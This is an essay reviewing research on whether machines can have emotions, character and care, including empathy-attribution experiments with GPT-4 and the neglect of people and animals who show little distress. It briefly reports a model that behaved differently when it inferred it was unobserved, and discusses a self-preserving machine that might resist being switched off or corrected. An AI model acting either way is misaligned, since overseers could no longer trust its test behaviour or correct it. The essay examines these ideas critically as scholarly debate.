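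Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts this evidence but argues that these states don't add up to a character, meaning a stable and integrated set of emotional dispositions. In Zare's view, a machine with a character would need three things:

- **Stakes of its own.** Some of its internal states must affect whether it can keep working. A model can ignore a sentence that describes a low battery, but a robot cannot ignore an empty one.
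- **Continuity over time.** Past events must change how it responds, not just sit in a log that it can look up.
- **A model of itself.** It needs a lasting sense of which history and commitments are its own.

A language model can write a grateful message because concepts related to gratitude are active in it, but it generally has no lasting obligation based on a memory of the favour. Shame requires even more, including a past that the model treats as its own and a reputation it could lose.

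Zare also points out that emotion vectors have no standard of correctness. Researchers can check whether a model represents a fact accurately. The nearest equivalent for an emotion is whether it is fitting, and nobody can determine that from the model's activity, so people have to make an independent moral judgment about what the situation calls for.

Zare separates an agent's reading of a situation from what it does with that reading. In simplified form:

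action = policy(internal state, estimated situation)

Two assistants may have the same policy of reporting any wrong they detect, but if only one notices that a manager took credit for someone else's work, only that one will report him. A test that uses only wrongs both can detect will not reveal this difference. Evaluators therefore need to check both whether a system responds well to a description of a wrong and whether it recognises the wrong without the description.

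Zare suggests testing whether a disposition is stable by pushing a system's internal activity away from its usual pattern for a while, then stopping and seeing whether the pattern returns in new situations. Researchers would compare this system with a second one that behaves the same way in ordinary tests, but only because it was instructed to. A pattern that returned could still be a bad one, since cruelty can be as stable as kindness.

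These conditions are too strong for some purposes. A smoke alarm has no character, but people rightly rely on it to detect fires. The continuity condition is also open to doubt. People who can no longer form new memories can still be kind, because they became kind earlier in life. Training might likewise leave a model with lasting dispositions that don't depend on remembering particular events. Zare agrees that training can change dispositions but doubts that good behaviour in tests shows they are the right ones, citing a model that behaved differently when it inferred that nobody was observing it. This doubt matters most if a machine has to act for people without supervision, because they then need it to be moved in the same way over time.

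### Something to lose

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) suggest that real concern for others could grow out of having a vulnerable body. An agent that can break down has to maintain itself. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, it also needs to keep its options open, so it has a reason to increase its empowerment. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later, and it is zero for an agent that can no longer act.

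Other agents can widen or narrow the options of a system without feelings, so it has a reason to keep those agents in good condition too. If it comes to rely on them, it may start to treat them as part of itself. The system should also be careful about actions that nobody can undo, such as smashing a glass jar.

A system can look after itself without being concerned about anything. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) treats distress as a threat to a body's internal balance. It notes that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, already restores this balance when it returns to its charger, but few people would say that the Roomba cares about anything.

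Shared vulnerability doesn't guarantee concern either. In Yoshida and Man's most complicated simulation, two agents moved around a field looking for food, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Here too, they helped only when they were programmed to count their partner's need as part of their own. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this work in support of their view, but it suggests that this programmed link mattered more than the shared danger. The simulation was a somewhat unfair test of whether dependence leads to care, because an agent lost little reward if a run ended with its partner's death.

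They also describe an agent that tries to keep its possible future movements as varied as it can. It gave up some of its own freedom to let a "pet" move more, though nobody had told it to help. But again, this happened when the program included the pet's states along with the agent's own.

An agent that helps others because they are useful to it has little reason to help those who are not. A dying patient in a care home can do almost nothing to widen a robot's options. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that a robot that had come to treat patients as part of itself would not calculate the benefit each time, just as parents don't with their children. That is possible, but they would need to show that the robot would stay attached to a patient who could no longer offer it anything.

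Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that tries to preserve itself might also resist people who want to switch it off or correct it. They answer that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares people's priorities. This is not very reassuring, since people share the same vulnerabilities and still fight wars. Having something to lose could help motivate a machine to act, but it would do little to help it detect harm and could make it worse at weighing harms, because it would then have its own interests to weigh against everyone else's.

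### An artificial impartial spectator

Smith's impartial spectator has no stake in the outcome, so a machine with nothing to lose might seem well suited to the role. Tomczak (2023) proposes this use of AI in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*. The spectator a person imagines knows only what that person knows and shares the prejudices of their society. An AI that had learned from a much wider range of people and situations could offer a second opinion. People would still make the decisions and be responsible for them.

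Tomczak sees several problems with the proposal. An AI that had learned from only one society would repeat that society's prejudices, and people who followed its advice would reinforce them. Users would need to be able to question its reasoning. Even then, if the AI's advice conflicted with a person's conscience, there might be no way to tell which was right. Tomczak also thinks following rules is not enough, because a spectator has to understand emotions to have true sympathy.

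Tomczak describes the AI's assessment as dispassionate, but Smith's spectator shares the victim's resentment when it is justified, and judges by that feeling. A machine that feels nothing could at most predict what the spectator would feel. Such predictions could still be useful. Hume's observer does something similar when he condemns a distant crime because he knows it would anger him if it were closer. Researchers could check the machine's predictions against the reactions of well-informed people who have nothing to gain from the case, although those people might share a prejudice.

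Today's models would need such checks. When researchers retold the same conflict from a different point of view, models changed about a quarter of their verdicts. The company asking a model about the colleague's complaint could describe the facts once from her side and once from the manager's, and distrust the verdict if it changed.

The philosopher Douglas Den Uyl raises a more basic question in AdamSmithWorks' *Artificial Sociality* (2025), which is whether a machine can enter another person's circumstances at all. In Adam Smith's account, the spectator tries to imagine every detail of the sufferer's situation, while the sufferer calms down to a level the spectator can share. Their feelings can harmonize but never become identical. Den Uyl stresses that both people have to work at this. Two people who just happen to feel the same have learned nothing about each other. He leaves open whether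 a machine could take part, though a brief trial of the companion chatbot Replika gave him the impression that such programs mostly tell people what they want to hear.

Entering someone's circumstances partly means finding out about them, which a model can do by asking the colleague, for example, whether the manager credited her on an earlier slide. But a model without feelings cannot adjust them to hers, and she may then have less reason to adjust her own. Smith thought that people calm down partly because they see themselves through the eyes of a listener who is less upset. A chatbot that matches her anger removes that influence. Barbosa and Costa similarly worry that people who rely on companion chatbots get less practice at handling disagreement, because these chatbots tend to mirror their users and make no demands. This fault comes from how companies design chatbots, since a chatbot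 without feelings could still stay calm and disagree with her.

### Why a reply can seem empathic

People readily see empathy in what language models write. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) showed participants advice to a friend who might be about to break up with a partner. People wrote half of the 100 texts, and GPT-4, an older model, wrote the other half. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had, regardless of who wrote it. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, a third group was told nothing about the author. The second had 500 and repeated the label on every page, because many people in the first had forgotten it.

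Participants rated three kinds of empathy from 1 to 5. Cognitive empathy meant detecting the friend's emotional state, emotional empathy meant seeming to have similar emotions or experiences, and motivational empathy meant wanting to engage with the friend. In the second experiment, GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice on cognitive empathy (4.17 against 3.50) and motivational empathy (4.28 against 3.93). The first experiment gave similar results. Emotional empathy scores did not differ significantly between human and GPT-4 texts in either experiment.

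The labels had less influence than earlier studies had suggested. They made no significant difference in the first experiment. In the second, people gave lower scores for emotional empathy (3.08 against 3.41) and overall quality (3.60 against 3.91) when they thought an AI had written the advice. Festor and colleagues chose texts that earlier readers had found especially human, so the results may not apply to ordinary chatbot replies. They also measured each kind of empathy with a single question, which makes the scores less precise.

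These ratings measure how the advice came across, not whether its author felt anything. If they tracked real feeling, and GPT-4 had none, the human texts should have scored higher on emotional empathy. The label also changed the emotional empathy scores, although it was false for about half of the texts. GPT-4's texts came from an experiment in which writers were told to seem human, so some may have described experiences the model never had. The people were writing to an imaginary friend for a study, so they may not have felt much either.

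Stenseke tells a story about a town that receives two robots. SentiBot comforts a child with a scraped knee and blushes when it knocks over some artwork. ContraX reasons from principles that everyone could accept, and when it makes a mistake in the town's budget, it calmly admits responsibility and proposes a correction. When a teenager called Lukas says that SentiBot may only be pretending to feel, a psychologist asks him what proof anyone has that Lukas himself isn't pretending.

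Her question is a good one, but Lukas has a body and a brain much like hers, which gives her a reason to think that his tears come from feelings like her own. A language model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it kind and comforting, and would probably produce comforting sentences whether or not it felt anything, so those sentences are weak evidence of feeling. This doesn't show that the model feels nothing, since a system could have feelings that its words don't reveal.

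Whether people see empathy in a machine still matters because it affects how much they trust the machine. Someone who feels understood may reveal more and accept worse advice. For example, the colleague might resign on the spot if the machine warmly advised her to.

### People and animals who show little distress

If a machine takes emotions as moral input, the people who express distress most forcefully may count most. Suppose one employee shouts about a missing parking space while another quietly mentions that the company has not paid him for a month. A machine that ranked complaints by the emotion in them would deal with the parking space first. If employees noticed this, they would learn to shout, and shouting would become an even less reliable sign of a serious problem.

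One reply is that the machine could use emotion to decide what to look into and the facts to decide how much it matters. The machine would ask both employees what had happened, then weigh a month's wages against a parking space. Strong emotion would still have some influence, which is reasonable because people tend to be more upset about larger losses.

This works less well for people who show nothing, because the machine may never ask them. Suppose that people who are used to speaking up look upset in 60 out of 100 cases where someone wrongs them, whereas people who have learned to hide distress do so in only 20. A machine that follows up every upset face will then look into three times as many of the wrongs done to the first group. Now suppose it also checks on a random quarter of those who look calm:

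| Out of 100 wrongs | Follows up upset faces only | Also checks a quarter of calm faces |
|---|---|---|
| People who speak up | 60 | 70 |
| People who hide distress | 20 | 40 |

The gap narrows but does not close, and the machine has to check on many people who haven't been wronged. If one incident in ten involves a wrong, and 15% of people look upset when nobody has wronged them, the machine would have to make about 200 extra checks in every 1,000 incidents to find 10 more wrongs in the first group or 20 more in the second. Many of the people it checked on might find the questions intrusive.

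A machine could instead compare each person with their own usual behaviour, so that a slight frown from someone who rarely frowns would count for more. This would help it detect a new harm to a quiet person. But it would hide long-lasting harm, because someone who has been miserable for years would look normal by their own standard.

Smith would reply that the machine should look at the situation more than the expression. A machine that knows someone has not been paid their wages can count this as a harm even if they smile. But the machine has to learn which situations are harmful, mainly from people who complained. If those who suffered a certain kind of harm kept quiet, the records may not show it as a harm at all. Designers could reduce this problem by interviewing such people privately, or by setting protections that apply whether or not anyone complains, such as a rule that the company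 must pay everyone on time.

Animals cannot say how they feel, and some are hard to read. Rabbits and other prey animals often hide signs of pain when people are near, and fish have no facial expressions that most people could interpret. Researchers have developed scales that score small changes in a rabbit's ears, eyes and cheeks, and a machine could learn to use them. For fish, it would have to rely on other evidence, such as whether the animal stops eating or avoids a place where it got hurt.

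Doctors once faced the same problem with newborn babies, whom they often operated on with little pain relief. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a trial with premature babies having surgery on a blood vessel near the heart. All of them received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, but only some received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. Those without fentanyl released more stress hormones during the operation and had more complications afterwards. The babies could not grimace or move, so nobody could have learned this by watching their faces. The researchers had to suspect that the babies were suffering before they thought to measure it.
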